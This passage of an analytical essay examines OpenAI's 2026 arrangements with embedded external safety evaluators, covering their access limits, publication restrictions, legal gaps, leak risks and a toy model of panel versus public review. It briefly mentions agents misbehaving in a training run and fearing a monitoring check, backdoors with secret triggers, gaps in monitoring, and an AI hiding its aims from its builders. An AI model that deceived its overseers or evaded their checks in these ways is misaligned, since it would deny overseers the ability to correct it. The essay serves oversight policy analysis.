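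| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

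The Apollo researchers embedded at OpenAI have narrower access than employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their access as "scoped". OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

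In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

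Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed. Mother Jones isn't a neutral critic, since its parent company has sued OpenAI, but the footnote is OpenAI's own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more favourable in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He calls the four organisations good choices and is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but he thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

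By December 2026, the public knew much about the terms of these agreements but little about what the evaluators had found. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* appeared on 13 November, so its six weeks of work would end around Christmas if they began that day. Apollo's four months would last until at least March 2027 if they began with the announcement.

### What the law adds

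A company that has only promised access can withdraw it. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and several other AI companies signed, doesn't change this. The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore its clause on external auditors without breaking the law. Tom's Guide describes the accord as a commitment to independent external auditors, while according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Trump "encouraged" companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

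The accord may still have some influence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. But the accord doesn't specify how much an auditor must see, so a company can honour it with a narrow audit.

SB 315 in Illinois would instead require audits by law. Anthropic supported it, along with the California and New York transparency laws. How much this requirement improves review depends largely on whether auditors can see unreleased models.

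Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could respond. The Decoder reports that he no longer considered the state bills enough. He wanted qualified third parties to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency with the power to block a model that failed. Aircraft already need this kind of approval. Without such a requirement, an embedded evaluator who finds a fatal flaw must rely on the company to act on it.

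### Paid, gagged, scarce and watched

Evaluators depend on the companies even when they take no money from them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals have done some harm whatever the reason, because an evaluator with full access to files may still need an employee to explain which ones matter. Legal protection for staff who speak to approved evaluators would help, without requiring the company to disclose anything publicly.

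Restrictions on publishing are harder to avoid. Apollo can't report what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. In response, Apollo has a right it calls "meta-transparency", which lets it tell readers what it couldn't check, whether OpenAI refused to confirm something, and how the missing evidence limits its conclusions. This is better than silence, but readers still have to trust Apollo, as they had to trust the Skipjack panel, whereas anyone with one of the cards could check Blaze's result.

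Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a leading AI company because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Tom's Guide repeats a film's estimate that fewer than 200 people work specifically on AI safety, which is probably too low now. If the estimate were right, placing four teams of six in each of five companies would require 120 of those people. Security clearances and limits on speech would reduce the supply further, and may be why more than half of the experts NIST invited in 1993 declined.

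A small group is also easier for spies to study. METR now works inside two rival companies, so a single informant there might learn secrets from both. The earlier calculation gave each reviewer a 0.2% chance of leaking. Twelve such reviewers have about a 2% chance of at least one leak. But if spies concentrate on the twelve and raise the chance to 2% each, the total is

1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 22%

which is more than for 100 ordinary reviewers. Reviewers would be less useful targets if they kept all their notes on the company's premises and saw only what their own question required. OpenAI's terms include a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods. A rule that each reviewer sees only part of the project would bring back the problem of compartments, though, because a flaw may lie between two parts.

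### A dozen insiders or a thousand strangers

A small panel with deep access and a large public with shallow access will tend to miss different flaws. Someone who can only question a model will probably miss a backdoor that needs a secret trigger, a failure during training, or a gap in the company's monitoring. From inside OpenAI, METR learned that a check the agents feared had apparently never existed, which it could not have established by questioning the model.

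The panel is more likely to miss problems that none of its members think to ask about or that fall just outside its agreed scope. OpenAI's METR assessment focuses on one training run. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro. Even an excellent study of one run could leave most of those incidents unexplained.

The earlier calculation can show how much this matters, using invented numbers. Suppose again that a fatal flaw exists with probability 0.3 and causes a loss of 1 if everyone misses it. An "inside" flaw is visible only in the project's records or the network's workings. Each of 12 panel members has a 10% chance of finding it, and members of the public have no chance. An "outside" flaw appears only when somebody uses the model in an unusual way. Each panel member has a 1% chance of finding it, and each of 1,000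 members of the public has a 0.5% chance. Each person has a 0.2% chance of leaking, and a leak causes a loss of 0.3 if it comes from the panel and 0.03 if it comes from the public.

| Who reviews the system | Expected loss if half of fatal flaws are outside flaws | Expected loss if a tenth are |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The panel | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| The public | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.11 |

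If half of the flaws are visible from outside, the panel alone provides only about half the benefit of using both. If a tenth are, the panel provides nearly all of it, and the harm from public leaks cancels out the benefit of what the public finds. The case for a small panel therefore depends heavily on how many fatal flaws are visible from outside. Kokotajlo worries about an AI that hides its aims from its builders, which would mostly be an inside flaw. An AI that behaves well until it meets a situation nobody tested would be an outside flaw.

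A panel can also use ideas from people who have no access. While Denning was testing Skipjack at the NSA, she used suggestions from Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who wasn't on the panel. An AGI project's embedded evaluators could likewise run the best tests that outsiders propose, if a team of six has time.
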